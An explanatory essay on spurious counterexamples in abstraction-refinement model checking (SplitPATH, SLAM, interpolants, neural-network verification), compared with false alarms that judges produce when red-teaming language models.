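# Spurious Counterexamples in Abstraction Refinement and False Positives in Red-Teaming

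## How a search for failures can report one that is not real

Model checking automatically checks whether a circuit or program can ever behave in a way its designers ruled out. Red-teaming, as AI developers use the term, means deliberately attacking a language model to see whether it will produce harmful output. Both sometimes report failures that are not real. Verification researchers have a standard way of handling false reports, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). They test each reported failure against the real system and use the false ones to improve the checker. In red-teaming, the usual response to a report is to change the model, so a false report can lead developers to alter a model that had behaved acceptably.

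### What a model checker does

A model checker treats a system as a set of states joined by transitions. A state is the value of every variable at one moment, and a transition is a step the system can take from one state to another. A path is an infinite sequence of these steps. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) describes a toy program with two variables that can each take four values and a reset switch that is on or off, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states.

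The specification is a statement of what the system must or must not do along its paths. Engineers write it in temporal logic, which adds operators for "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Two examples are "two processes never use the printer at once" and "a process that asks for the printer eventually gets it". The model checker searches the whole graph of states, and if it finds a path that breaks the specification, it prints that path as a counterexample. For a specification of the form "on every path, p eventually holds", the counterexample is an endless path on which p never holds. Some engineers use model checkers only for the counterexamples, according to *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis.

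The number of states makes verification difficult. A system of n processes running in parallel, each with m states, can have mⁿ states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. *Model-Based Verification* (Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues, 2001), a set of guidelines from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, gives a small example in which four processes, each with three variables of five possible values, have about 250 million states (5¹²). Verifiers call this growth the state explosion problem. By storing sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state, researchers verified some systems with more than 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰, but the gain depends on regularities in the design. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) reports that two leading model checkers of the time still failed on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with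 about 500 latches (circuit elements that hold one bit each).

### Checking a simpler system instead

Verifiers therefore check an abstraction, a smaller model that merges many states of the real, or concrete, system into one. A merging rule h maps each concrete state s to its abstract state h(s). The usual construction, existential abstraction, draws a transition from abstract state a to abstract state b whenever at least one concrete state in a has a transition to one in b. An abstract state is a starting state if any of its members is one. States may merge only if they agree on every basic fact that the specification mentions. If the specification mentions red, for example, a red state cannot merge with a green one.

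This construction preserves every path the system can take, because applying h to each state of a concrete path s₀, s₁, s₂, … gives a path in the abstraction. The abstraction may also have paths that match nothing in the system, because an abstract path can enter a group of states at one member and leave it from another that the system could not have reached at that point.

Clarke and colleagues show the effect with a traffic light that changes from red to green, from green to yellow, and from yellow back to red. The specification, AG AF(state = red), requires that at every point on every path, the light is red now or will be later. The light satisfies this specification. Merging green and yellow into one abstract state called "go" turns the step from red to green into a step from red to go, and the step from yellow to red into a step from go to red. The step from green to yellow becomes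 a step from go to itself, because both colors are now in the same abstract state.

The abstraction lets a path repeat that last step any number of times. The path red, go, go, go and so on forever never returns to red, so the model checker reports it as a counterexample. The real light can follow this path only through red, green and yellow, which match red, go and go, and then it must turn red. A counterexample that exists in the abstraction but not in the concrete system is called spurious.

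Lewis and colleagues, who reuse the example, observe that deleting the loop from go to go would make the specification true of both the light and the abstraction. But the loop stands for a real step, green to yellow, and without it the abstraction no longer covers everything the light does. For instance, the claim that the light never stays off red for two steps in a row would be true in the pruned abstraction but false of the light.

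The extra behaviour is tolerable because the errors all fall on one side. If no path of the abstraction breaks the specification, no path of the system does either, since every path of the system has its image in the abstraction. A property proved on the abstraction therefore holds of the system, while a failure found on the abstraction may be real or spurious. This guarantee covers only universal properties, the ones that speak of all paths. "There is some path on which the light never returns to red" is true of the abstraction and false of the light. (The opposite construction, which removes behaviour from the system instead of adding it, has the opposite error: the failures it turns up are real, but a clean result proves nothing.)

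The older papers use "positive" and "negative" in the opposite sense from most readers today. In 2000 Clarke and colleagues classed their method among "false negative techniques", and in the journal version they explained that such abstractions admit "only false negatives (erroneous counterexamples)". For them a positive result meant that the specification held. In testing and in work on language models, a positive is a reported failure, so an erroneous counterexample is a false positive. The term "false alarm" avoids this confusion and covers both spurious counterexamples and mistaken red-team reports.

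CEGAR is a loop of three steps:

1. Build a first, coarse abstraction from the text of the program.
2. Run the model checker on the abstraction. If the specification holds, stop, because it holds of the system too. If a counterexample appears, test it against the concrete system and, if it is real, report it and stop.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, refine the abstraction: split a merged state so that this counterexample can no longer occur, then return to step 2.

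For the traffic light, a single refinement that splits "go" back into green and yellow removes the false alarm, though it also restores the whole original system. In a design with hundreds of variables, engineers hope that a few splits will settle the question while most of the detail stays merged. A spurious counterexample leads to changes only in the abstraction, never in the circuit or program.

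### The red-teaming loop

Red-teaming also runs in a loop. A person or program makes an attempt, typically a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, and the model responds. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. If it does, the prompt and response become a finding. For an agent that acts through software tools, the finding is a log of its actions. Developers then correct the model or the filters around it, and the attempts begin again.

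The judge may be a word list that checks for refusal phrases, a classifier that sorts text into safe and unsafe, another language model with written instructions, or a person. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, of which 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 used refusal lists and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Every judge applies a harm criterion, a rule that separates harmful from acceptable output, whether or not anyone has written it down. The harm criterion plays the same role as the specification in model checking, but it is usually much less precise.

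Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the model. This is easy to confuse with precision, the share of reported failures that are real, but precision cannot be calculated from the attack success rate alone. If a judge flags 50 responses out of 1,000 attempts and is wrong about 20 of them, the attack success rate is 5% and the precision is 60%.

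The attack success rate also does not measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero under an accurate judge, but it would be useless. Only 3 of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues evaluated utility.

The comparison with model checking is imperfect because a red-team attempt normally runs on the concrete system. The system has already produced the response, so nobody has to ask whether the behaviour can occur, as they would with the endless "go". They still have to ask whether the behaviour was a failure.

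### Where false alarms come from

Across the two fields, false alarms have three main sources. One is a model of the system that is too coarse, as with the traffic light. Stephan Merz warns in a chapter of *Modeling and Verification of Real-Time Systems* that an error found by a model checker may come from an inaccurate abstraction. This should be less common in red-teaming, where the attempts run on the AI model itself. It could still happen if the public can only use the model through a filter, but a team attacked it without the filter and reported responses that the filter would have blocked.

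A false alarm can also come from a wrong specification or a wrong assumption about the system's environment. Lewis and colleagues advise engineers who get a counterexample to check the claim first, then the model, and only then suspect the system, though they add that the causes can occur together. Two of their sample requirements show how a claim can be wrong. A screen saver should come on after some minutes without input, and it should never show while a critical alarm is showing. If a critical alarm stays on that long without input, a system that correctly keeps the screen saver off violates the first requirement. The counterexample describes the system accurately, but the requirement is wrong because it has no exception for critical alarms.

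Wrong assumptions about the environment are harder to spot because people may not have written them down. For a program with several parallel processes, a model checker by default includes in its search runs in which one process never gets a turn, and it may report that this process waits for ever. If the real scheduler gives every process its turn, no such run exists. Engineers exclude these runs with a fairness constraint, which restricts the search to runs in which every process keeps getting turns. Whether the original report was a false alarm depends on how the scheduler behaves, which the program text may not specify.

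The remaining source is a judge that misclassifies the behaviour. Model checking hardly has this problem, since whether a path violates a formula can be calculated. In red-teaming, these errors can outnumber real failures. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of tools for automated penetration testing, describes a test set-up that reported many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). Manual inspection showed that most of the responses were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which had triggered the scoring program. Wan and colleagues found a similar fault in OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored responses without the requests that led to them and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

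Some cases are harder to classify. In another example from Wan and colleagues, a model that was asked for fake news produced an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A refusal list counts this as a successful attack because the response contains no refusal phrase. This result could equally be called a misreading of a joke or the correct application of a bad harm criterion, namely that anything short of a refusal is a failure.

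## Checking a counterexample against the real system

To test a counterexample, a verifier checks whether any run of the concrete system passes, in order, through the groups of concrete states that the abstract path represents. Trying candidate sequences one at a time is impractical for long paths, because n groups of k concrete states give kⁿ sequences. Clarke and colleagues instead follow all the candidates together, one step at a time.

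### Following a path with sets of states

Their algorithm, SplitPATH, works as follows:

1. Take all the starting states of the concrete system that lie in the first abstract state. These form the set S₁.
2. Find every concrete state that the system can reach in one transition from a member of S₁, and keep the ones that lie in the second abstract state. These form S₂.
3. Carry on along the path in the same way, each time stepping from the newest set, until the path ends or a set is empty.

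In symbols, S₁ = h⁻¹(ŝ₁) ∩ I and Sᵢ = Img(Sᵢ₋₁, R) ∩ h⁻¹(ŝᵢ). The i-th abstract state on the path is ŝᵢ, and h⁻¹(ŝᵢ) is the set of concrete states that h maps to it. I is the set of starting states, R is the set of transitions, and Img(S, R) is the set of states reachable from S in one transition.

If the last set has a member, SplitPATH reports a real counterexample. If it finds an empty set, it returns that set's position and the last non-empty set. The refinement step uses these to determine how to split a group.

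The algorithm relies on a lemma that an abstract path corresponds to a concrete counterexample exactly when none of the sets S₁, …, Sₙ is empty. Clarke and colleagues prove the two directions separately. First, if a concrete run s₁, …, sₙ matches the path, then s₁ is in S₁. Each later state lies in the right group and is reachable in one transition from a member of the previous set, so none of the sets is empty.

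Conversely, if no set is empty, we can build a real run backwards from any state in Sₙ. Some state in Sₙ₋₁ must have a transition to it, so we choose that state and repeat the step until we reach S₁, whose members are all starting states. Building the run forwards could fail, because a state chosen early may not lead through the later sets to Sₙ.

A small example from the same work has one variable with values from 1 to 12. The abstraction groups these values in threes to form four abstract states, and the model checker reports a counterexample that passes through all four in order.

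| Abstract state | Concrete states behind it | Set that SplitPATH computes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | S₁ = {1, 2, 3} |
| Second | 4, 5, 6 | S₂ = {4, 5, 6} |
| Third | 7, 8, 9 | S₃ = {9} |
| Fourth | 10, 11, 12 | S₄ = empty |

The real system cannot take the third step of the path. A run that follows the path can enter the third group only at state 9, which has no transition into the fourth group. The abstraction includes the step because state 7 has such a transition, but no run reaches state 7. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and refinement will have to separate state 7 from state 9.

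Tian and Duan (2011), in *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking*, propose checking each abstract state against its neighbours. For each group on the path, they check whether some member is both reachable from the group before and able to lead on to the group after, allowing for steps inside the group. If a group has no such member, the counterexample is spurious. Several processors can check different groups at once. Checking only neighbours may not always be enough, but it gives the right answer on the twelve-state example, since runs enter the third group at 9 and could leave it only from 7.

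As defined, however, this test can accept a path that no real run follows. In a modified version of the example, runs enter the second group only at 4 and 5, which both lead to 9. The unreached state 6 leads to 7, and 7 leads to 10, where the system halts. State 7 now has a predecessor in the second group and a successor in the fourth, so the third group passes the test, as do the others. But every real run still gets stuck at 9. SplitPATH correctly rejects the path because it carries forward only the states that runs have reached: S₂ is {4, 5}, S₃ is {9} and S₄ is empty.

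Carrying the sets forward requires a successor computation for every step. SplitPATH saves some work by storing each set as a formula instead of listing its members, but Clarke and colleagues describe the successor computation as one of the major bottlenecks in verification. A path of n abstract states needs at most n − 1 of these computations, and each one keeps only states in the next group. Checking a path should therefore usually take much less work than searching the whole concrete system.

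The test also works when the abstraction is looser than the definition requires. Computing the exact abstraction of a large design often takes too much computation, so tools use an approximation with extra transitions that no concrete transition justifies. SplitPATH follows the concrete system's transitions, so it rejects a path that depends on one of these extra transitions, just as it rejects the path through state 7. Clarke and colleagues rely on this in their technical report to show that the method still works with approximate abstractions.

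### Counterexamples that loop

SplitPATH works only on finite paths, but some counterexamples, like the traffic light's, are infinite. A model checker prints an infinite path as a finite beginning (red) followed by a loop (go) that repeats forever.

One could run SplitPATH around the loop repeatedly until a set is empty or matches a set from an earlier round, but this can take extremely long. One abstract loop may correspond to several concrete loops of different lengths, and a run may enter them in different rounds. Suppose the abstract loop corresponds to four separate concrete loops that return to their starting points after 2, 3, 5 and 7 rounds. If a run can enter each of them at one state, the sets repeat only every 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 rounds. In general, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

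Clarke and colleagues prove that far fewer rounds are enough. If the smallest group on the loop has m concrete states, writing the loop out m + 1 times turns the counterexample into a finite path that SplitPATH can check. The original counterexample is real exactly when this finite path is.

The proof is a counting argument. If a concrete run follows the finite path, it visits the smallest group at least m + 1 times. The group has only m members, so the run visits one of them at least twice. The system can repeat what it did between those two visits forever, which gives a real endless counterexample. Conversely, if a real endless counterexample exists, its opening stretch follows the finite path. In the example with four loops, each group must contain at least 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17 concrete states. If the smallest has exactly 17, 18 copies of the loop replace the 210 rounds.

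For the traffic light, the only group on the loop is "go", which has two members, green and yellow. So m = 2, and the path to test is red, go, go, go. Yellow leads only to red, so the sets are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and then the empty set, which means the counterexample is spurious.

The extra copy is needed because with only two copies the path would be red, go, go. The real light does follow that path, through red, green and yellow, so the test would wrongly report a real failure. The theorem in the 2000 conference paper by Clarke and colleagues gives the number of copies as m. The technical report from January of that year and the 2003 journal version both give m + 1, which the traffic light example shows is correct.

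In a coarse abstraction, even the smallest group may contain millions of concrete states, so the bound can still be large. The implementation therefore starts with an ordinary model check, restricted to the concrete states that correspond to the counterexample's abstract states. Clarke and colleagues found this slightly slower when the search finds nothing, but in many cases it found a real failure sooner.

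Such a search can also find a real failure near a spurious one. In one of their examples, the reported loop alternates between two groups of states, which no concrete run can do forever. But one concrete state in the first group has a transition to itself, so the system can stay there forever. If staying there also violates the specification, the system is faulty even though the reported path was spurious.

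### Turning a program path into a formula

Programs have too many states for the method in the examples above to work directly. Two 32-bit integers alone have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, about 18 billion billion. But the question that SplitPATH answers can be written as one logical formula: s₁ is a starting state, each sᵢ has a transition to sᵢ₊₁, and each sᵢ lies in the right group. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then look for a matching run without computing the sets. Tian and Duan note that later implementations of SplitPATH already used a solver for hardware-style systems.

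For software the formula follows the text of the program. Take these four lines, in which the assertion on line 4 is the specification:

```
1  read x and y
2  if x > y:
3      x = x - y
4      assert x > 0
```

Suppose the abstraction tracks only the current line and whether x is positive. It has no information about y, so it allows x to be either positive or not after the subtraction on line 3. The model checker therefore reports a counterexample that runs lines 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order and ends with the assertion failing.

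Translating this path takes a few simple rules. An assignment becomes an equation, and the variable gets a new name each time it changes, so x₀ is the value that the program reads and x₁ is the value after line 3. A branch that the path takes becomes a condition that must hold. The failing assertion becomes its own negation, because the solver is looking for an input that breaks it. The result is:

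x₀ > y₀ and x₁ = x₀ − y₀ and x₁ ≤ 0

No integers satisfy all three parts, since the first two make x₁ at least 1. The solver reports a contradiction, so the path is spurious, and the abstraction will need to track whether x is greater than y. *SLAM 2*, a set of lecture slides by Bloem (2005), treats an even smaller path the same way. The program sets x to 4, checks that x is 4, adds 1 and asserts that x is 5. The negated assertion, that x is not 5, contradicts the lines before it.

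If we change line 2 to "if x ≥ y", the first part of the formula becomes x₀ ≥ y₀, and the solver can return x₀ = 7 and y₀ = 7, which give x₁ = 0. This counterexample is real, and a developer can use it as a test case by running the program on 7 and 7 to see the assertion fail.

The formula has to describe the arithmetic the program actually uses. In a language where 32-bit integers wrap around on overflow, the original program can fail after all. With x = 2,000,000,000 and y = −2,000,000,000, x − y should be 4,000,000,000, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer and wraps around to −294,967,296. A solver that uses ordinary mathematical integers would classify this path as spurious and miss a real failure. This is worse than a false alarm because the verifier may then report that the program is correct.

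A contradiction also rules out only the path that produced it. It proves that no input can follow that path, which no amount of testing could do, but the tool must separately check any other path to the same assertion. Each additional pass through a loop creates another path.

SLAM, a Microsoft Research project, was an early tool that worked this way. It began in early 2000 with the aim of checking automatically that a C program uses an external library correctly (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*). *An overview of SLAM* (Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2009) describes its loop. One component builds an abstraction that replaces the program's data with true-or-false facts, and another searches the abstraction for a counterexample. A third, Newton, checks whether the real program can follow the counterexample's path. If it can, SLAM reports a bug. If not,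 SLAM looks for new facts that rule the path out.

BLAST, a Berkeley tool for C programs, used the same general method but built its abstraction during the search, making it only as precise as each part of the program required. SLAM became the engine of Static Driver Verifier, which checks Windows device drivers. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* page, the company now maintains the tool for older products, and drivers for current versions of Windows have to pass tests with a different analyser, CodeQL.

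### When the solver has no answer

A solver may find values that satisfy the formula, prove that there are none, or give up. For the four-line program, it can always reach an answer in principle, because the formula contains only addition, subtraction and comparison, for which complete methods exist. Formulas that multiply variables together are much harder to solve. Suppose a branch tests whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Integers that satisfy this exist, but mathematicians found the first ones only in 2019, and each has 17 digits. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in integers.

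With 32-bit or 64-bit variables there are finitely many inputs, so the solver can in principle always find an answer. But it may take too long, and if it times out, the verifier can neither confirm nor refute the counterexample, just as with an undecidable formula.

The tool can then report the path anyway, though it may be a false alarm that a person will have to investigate. Dropping the path is worse because it might be a real failure, so finding no other counterexample would not prove that the program satisfies the specification.

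The tool can also refine the abstraction as if the path were spurious. Splitting groups never removes real behaviour from an abstraction, so if the failure is real, the model checker can find it again in the next round. But without a contradiction from the solver to show which facts are missing, the tool has to guess, and it may keep refining without ever eliminating the path.

Some false alarms get through even though the tool checks every counterexample. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) attributes them partly to undecidability and partly to approximations that speed up the tool but can leave it unable to rule out a false alarm. The paper adds that the refinement loop may never end. If it runs out of time or memory, the last counterexample it produced is certainly a false alarm, presumably because the tool would have stopped at a real one.

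### What a real path leaves open

The concrete system can follow any path that passes the check, provided that the tool has an accurate description of the system. A device driver's own code is available in full, but the driver constantly calls the operating system, which is far too large to analyse along with it. Static Driver Verifier therefore combines the driver's code with a model of the operating system. *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2016) lists this model as a separate component from the verification engine.

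The check does not catch errors in that model. If the model allows a system call to return an error code that the real call never returns at that point, the solver will accept a path on which the driver receives this code and then misbehaves, although no driver on a real machine would take that path. The "concrete" system in the check is itself an abstraction, and the tool has nothing more exact to compare it with. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues report in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that the tool gives false alarms for this reason when engineers apply it to new classes of drivers without first modelling their environment.

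The check also does not test whether the behaviour is wrong. SplitPATH uses the abstract path, the merging rule, and the concrete system's starting states and transitions, but not the specification. It doesn't need the specification because merged states agree on every fact the specification depends on, so a concrete run that matches the abstract path violates the specification in the same way. If the specification is mistaken, the run still violates it, but the behaviour may be acceptable.

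In the four-line program with "x ≥ y", the solver shows that x can be 0 on line 4. If the next line divides by x, this is a serious bug. If x is an account balance after a payment, zero may be acceptable, and the programmer should have written "assert x ≥ 0". The solver returns 7 and 7 in both cases, so someone who knows what the program is for has to decide whether to correct the program or the assertion. Similarly, replaying a red-team finding can show that a model produces a response, but not that the response is harmful.

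## Removing a false alarm by refining the abstraction, and the alarms that remain

When SplitPATH rejects a counterexample, it also finds the place where the abstraction went wrong. In the twelve-state example, real runs get as far as the third group, {7, 8, 9}, and cannot go on to the fourth. Clarke and colleagues sort the members of such a group into three sets:

- states that a run following the path can reach, here {9}
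- states that no such run reaches but that have a transition into the next group, here {7}
- all other states, here {8}

Refinement has to put 7 and 9 in different groups, and 8 can go with either. Suppose 8 stays with 7. The abstraction can then step from the second group into {9}, which has no transition to the fourth group. The group {7, 8} has one, but nothing in the second group leads to 7 or 8, so the path is gone.

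One split does not always remove a false alarm. In the modified example, the unreached state 6 leads to 7. After the same split, the abstraction still has a path from the second group through {7, 8} to the fourth, because 6 belongs to the second group. The model checker reports this path, and SplitPATH now stops one group earlier, where runs reach 4 and 5 but only 6 leads to {7, 8}. Separating 6 from 4 and 5 removes the false alarm, since no state in the first group leads to 6.

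### Where to cut

Splitting a group in two is easy with a single variable, but real designs have many, and the merging rule of Clarke and colleagues works on clusters of related variables separately. An abstract state then combines one class of values from each cluster. To split that state, the tool has to split one of these classes, which also splits every other abstract state that uses the same class. A poorly chosen split can therefore add abstract states far from where the false alarm arose.

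The best refinement is the coarsest one, which separates the two sets with the fewest new groups. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof uses the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into groups in which every node is linked to every other. The difficulty comes from leftover states like state 8, because each could go on either side and the choices affect one another. If there are no leftover states, the PolyRefine algorithm finds the coarsest refinement in polynomial time.

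PolyRefine compares each variable's values in pairs. Two values may stay merged only if swapping one for the other never turns a reachable state into an unreachable one. If there are leftover states, the tool adds them to the states that must be kept apart from the reachable ones and runs PolyRefine as before. The result always separates the two sets, but it may use more groups than necessary.

Suppose a group has six states, in which x is 0, 1 or 2 and y is 0 or 1. Real runs reach only (0, 0), and only (2, 0) has the transition that causes the false alarm. Cutting between x = 1 and x = 2 separates these two states and gives two groups. PolyRefine has to separate (0, 0) from all five other states, including (0, 1), so it cuts on both x and y, which gives four groups. Clarke and colleagues found that this shortcut worked well in their experiments.

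On a finite system, the loop must end because every refinement splits at least one group, and no group can have fewer than one state. The twelve-state example starts with four groups, so it allows at most eight splits. In the worst case, the abstraction becomes the original system again and the method saves no work. The proof covers only specifications whose counterexamples are single paths or loops, which excludes some of the more complicated formulas.

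In practice, the loop can stop long before that. The design of Fujitsu's multimedia processor, which two leading model checkers could not handle, was about 61,500 lines long in a hardware description language. Fujitsu engineers had simplified it by hand to about 10,600 lines with roughly 500 latches, which the tool represented with about 350 variables. The tool abstracted 144 of these variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a previously unknown bug. Other researchers had already examined the simplified design with a method that searched only where its users directed it.

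People had done the first simplification, so the "concrete" system in this experiment was already an abstraction. CEGAR finished a job that other automatic tools could not, but the experiment does not show that it could have started from the full design. On five smaller public designs, the benefit of CEGAR depended on how difficult the design was. For a model of a PCI bus, which connects parts of a computer, it took less than a quarter of the time that a standard reduction needed. On three of the others, the difference was small.

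### Many refinements remove the same alarm

Programs allow even more choices of refinement than circuits, because the tool can add any fact about the variables to the abstraction. Manevich, Field and colleagues give an example in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains* of a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 three times and asserts that x is less than 10. The initial abstraction loses the value of x, so the tool reports a failure.

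One refinement records exact values along the way: x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3. Another records upper limits: x < 7, x < 8, x < 9 and x < 10. Both remove the false alarm, and each adds only three facts to those the abstraction already had. But if the program could also start with x = 5, the exact values would no longer cover every run, while the upper limits would still prove the assertion.

Picking the best refinement for each counterexample may not lead to the best abstraction overall. Manevich and colleagues compare three ways of ranking refinements and show that, for two of them, a series of locally best choices can end in a worse abstraction than necessary.

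Engineers at Intel had a similar problem with circuits. Their tool abstracts a circuit by disconnecting some internal signals, so that each can take any value, and refines the abstraction by reconnecting some of them. Glusman, Kamhi and colleagues report in *Multiple-Counterexample Guided Iterative Abstraction Refinement* that insisting on eliminating a single counterexample tends to add more logic than the proof needs. They instead analyse all counterexamples of a given length together and reconnect a few signals whose disconnection probably causes all of them.

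### When refinement never ends

If a program's variables can take infinitely many values, a poor choice of facts can keep the loop running forever. Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, show this with a short counting program, rewritten here in the style of the earlier example:

```
1  x = i
2  y = j
3  while x != 0:
4      x = x - 1
5      y = y - 1
6  if i == j:
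7      assert y == 0
```

The assertion always holds. If i equals j, then x and y start equal and fall together, so y is 0 when x reaches 0.

A tool that takes its facts directly from each counterexample may never find this. Suppose the first counterexample skips the loop, which requires i to be 0. The tool refutes it and adds the facts x = 0, y = 0, i = 0, j = 0 and i = j. The next counterexample goes round the loop once, so the tool adds x = 1, y = 1, i = 1 and j = 1. A path with two passes then requires facts about the number 2, and so on. Each refinement removes the false alarm for only one number of passes.

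With 32-bit integers the process would end in principle, but it could take billions of refinements. The three facts i = j, x = 0 and x = y are enough to prove the assertion for every number of passes. The tool already has the first two but lacks x = y, which no single path requires it to add.

### Asking why a path is impossible

An interpolant is a more general fact extracted from the proof that a path is impossible. To find one, the tool splits the path's formula in two at some point in the program. The interpolant follows from the part before the split, contradicts the part after it, and contains only variables that appear in both. It is therefore true at that point and enough to make the rest of the path impossible.

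The four-line program from the previous section gave the impossible formula x₀ > y₀ and x₁ = x₀ − y₀ and x₁ ≤ 0. If we cut the formula after the subtraction, the two parts share only x₁, and x₁ > 0 is an interpolant. If we cut it after the test on line 2, they share x₀ and y₀, and x₀ > y₀ is an interpolant. The tool therefore needs to track only whether x is greater than y after line 2 and whether x is positive after line 3, not the particular values of x and y.

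*Refinement of Trace Abstraction*, by Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski, uses interpolants to remove whole families of paths. In its example, a program sets x and y to 0, adds 1 to x any number of times, and asserts that neither variable is −1. The first counterexample goes through the loop once and ends with y equal to −1. This is impossible because y starts at 0 and the loop never changes it, however many times it runs. The tool therefore removes every path that is impossible for this reason.

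In the next counterexample, x is −1 after one pass. The choice of interpolant matters more here, since the loop does change x. The interpolant x = 1 would rule out only that path, while one such as x ≥ 0 stays true however often the program adds 1, so it rules out such paths with any number of passes. With this second refinement, no counterexamples remain and the program is proved correct.

However, a solver won't necessarily find the general fact. In Jhala and McMillan's counting program, it can rule out the path with one pass through the loop using x = i − 1 and y = j − 1, the path with two passes using x = i − 2 and y = j − 2, and so on, so refinement again runs forever.

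Jhala and McMillan prevent this by restricting the numbers that an interpolant may contain. At first, the tool allows only 0. This rules out x = i − 1, so the solver has to find another interpolant, such as "if i = j, then x = y", which holds after any number of passes and completes the proof. If the solver cannot refute some path within the restriction, the tool allows 1 as well, then 2, and so on.

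This procedure is guaranteed to find enough facts if a suitable proof exists. Each restriction permits only finitely many facts, so the tool cannot keep adding them forever without raising the limit, and it never needs to raise the limit beyond the numbers in the proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that have no proof of this form, and it does not limit how long the search takes. Terauchi and Unno argue in *Relaxed Stratification* that deciding whether an explanation exists within an exact restriction is hard for many kinds of formula and slows the tool considerably, so they propose a looser restriction.

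### Merging and splitting neurons

Researchers have also applied CEGAR to neural networks. Under a typical specification, small changes to an image must not change a classifier's answer. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, whose neurons compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with 0 if it is negative. Verifying such a network exactly is NP-complete, so verifying a smaller network instead could save a lot of computation.

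Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, proposed abstracting a network by merging neurons. A simple network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and two neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its output, a + b, is the distance between the inputs, so it never exceeds 1. The specification requires the output to stay below 1.5.

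To merge a and b, we can replace them with a neuron c that has the larger of their two weights for each input. This gives c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the smaller network's output is 2c. Because the inputs are never negative, c is at least as large as both a and b, so 2c is at least as large as a + b. Therefore, if the smaller network's output stays below some limit, the original's does too.

With both inputs at 1, the smaller network outputs 4, which is above the required bound of 1.5, so a verifier would report this input as a counterexample. The original network outputs 0 on the same input, so the counterexample is spurious and the verifier splits c back into a and b. If the specification had required an output below 0.5, the inputs 1 and 0 would have been a real counterexample, since the original network outputs 1 on them.

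Checking a counterexample is much easier for a neural network than for a program. A program path doesn't specify the inputs, so a solver has to search for inputs that follow the path. A counterexample for a neural network is a complete input, so running the original network on it once shows whether it is real.

Several methods differ mainly in how they choose which neurons to merge. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave similarly on some inputs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a method that merges neurons with similar ranges of values. This method sets the weights and biases so that the next layer of the smaller network covers every output the original layer can produce. As in the earlier work, the verifier tests each counterexample on the original network before accepting it.

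### Keeping the neurons and refining their bounds

Most leading verifiers now keep all the neurons and simplify what each one computes, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026). If a neuron's weighted sum can be negative or positive, the verifier replaces the bent line of ReLU with the region between two straight lines. This region includes outputs that the neuron can never produce, which can cause false alarms.

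To refine the abstraction, the verifier considers separately the case where the neuron's sum is negative and the case where it is not, which is called branching. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the error for that neuron disappears. A network with n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so the process must end, though 2ⁿ can be enormous.

The order in which a verifier branches therefore matters. Li and colleagues argue that most verifiers don't use the information in a spurious counterexample to choose this order. In their example with two neurons, the sum of neuron A ranges from −2 to 18 and that of neuron B from −4 to 4. A rule that splits the neuron with the wider range first would start with A.

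At the spurious counterexample, however, A's sum is 8 and B's is 0. The upper line for A gives 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, which is 1 more than the correct output. The upper line for B gives 0.5 × 0 + 2 = 2, but the correct output is 0. B's error is twice A's, so splitting B should help more if both neurons affect the result equally.

Their method, DRG-BaB, multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the result and splits the neuron with the highest score. They compared it with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates the benefit of each split without using the counterexample. The figures below are for networks that classify small images, and BaBSR's result is given first.

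| Benchmark | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 → 8 | 1 → 0 | 9.8 → 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 → 52,884 | 5 → 4 | 25.2 → 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 → 48,757 | 52 → 50 | 40.7 → 29.4 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 → 996 | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 9.6 |

The mean number of branches fell on two benchmarks and rose on two. The medians barely changed, so a few difficult cases account for most of the differences. These figures don't measure the effect of merging neurons, because DRG-BaB doesn't change the network's structure.

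Li and colleagues also tested how much the spurious counterexample itself contributes by measuring the neurons' errors at the centre of the input range instead, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. On the Deep benchmark, the mean number of branches rose only from 8 to 11, so most of the improvement over BaBSR must have come from other parts of the method. On the Wide benchmark, it rose from 52,884 to 79,847, so the counterexample helped there, though BaBSR needed fewer branches than either version.

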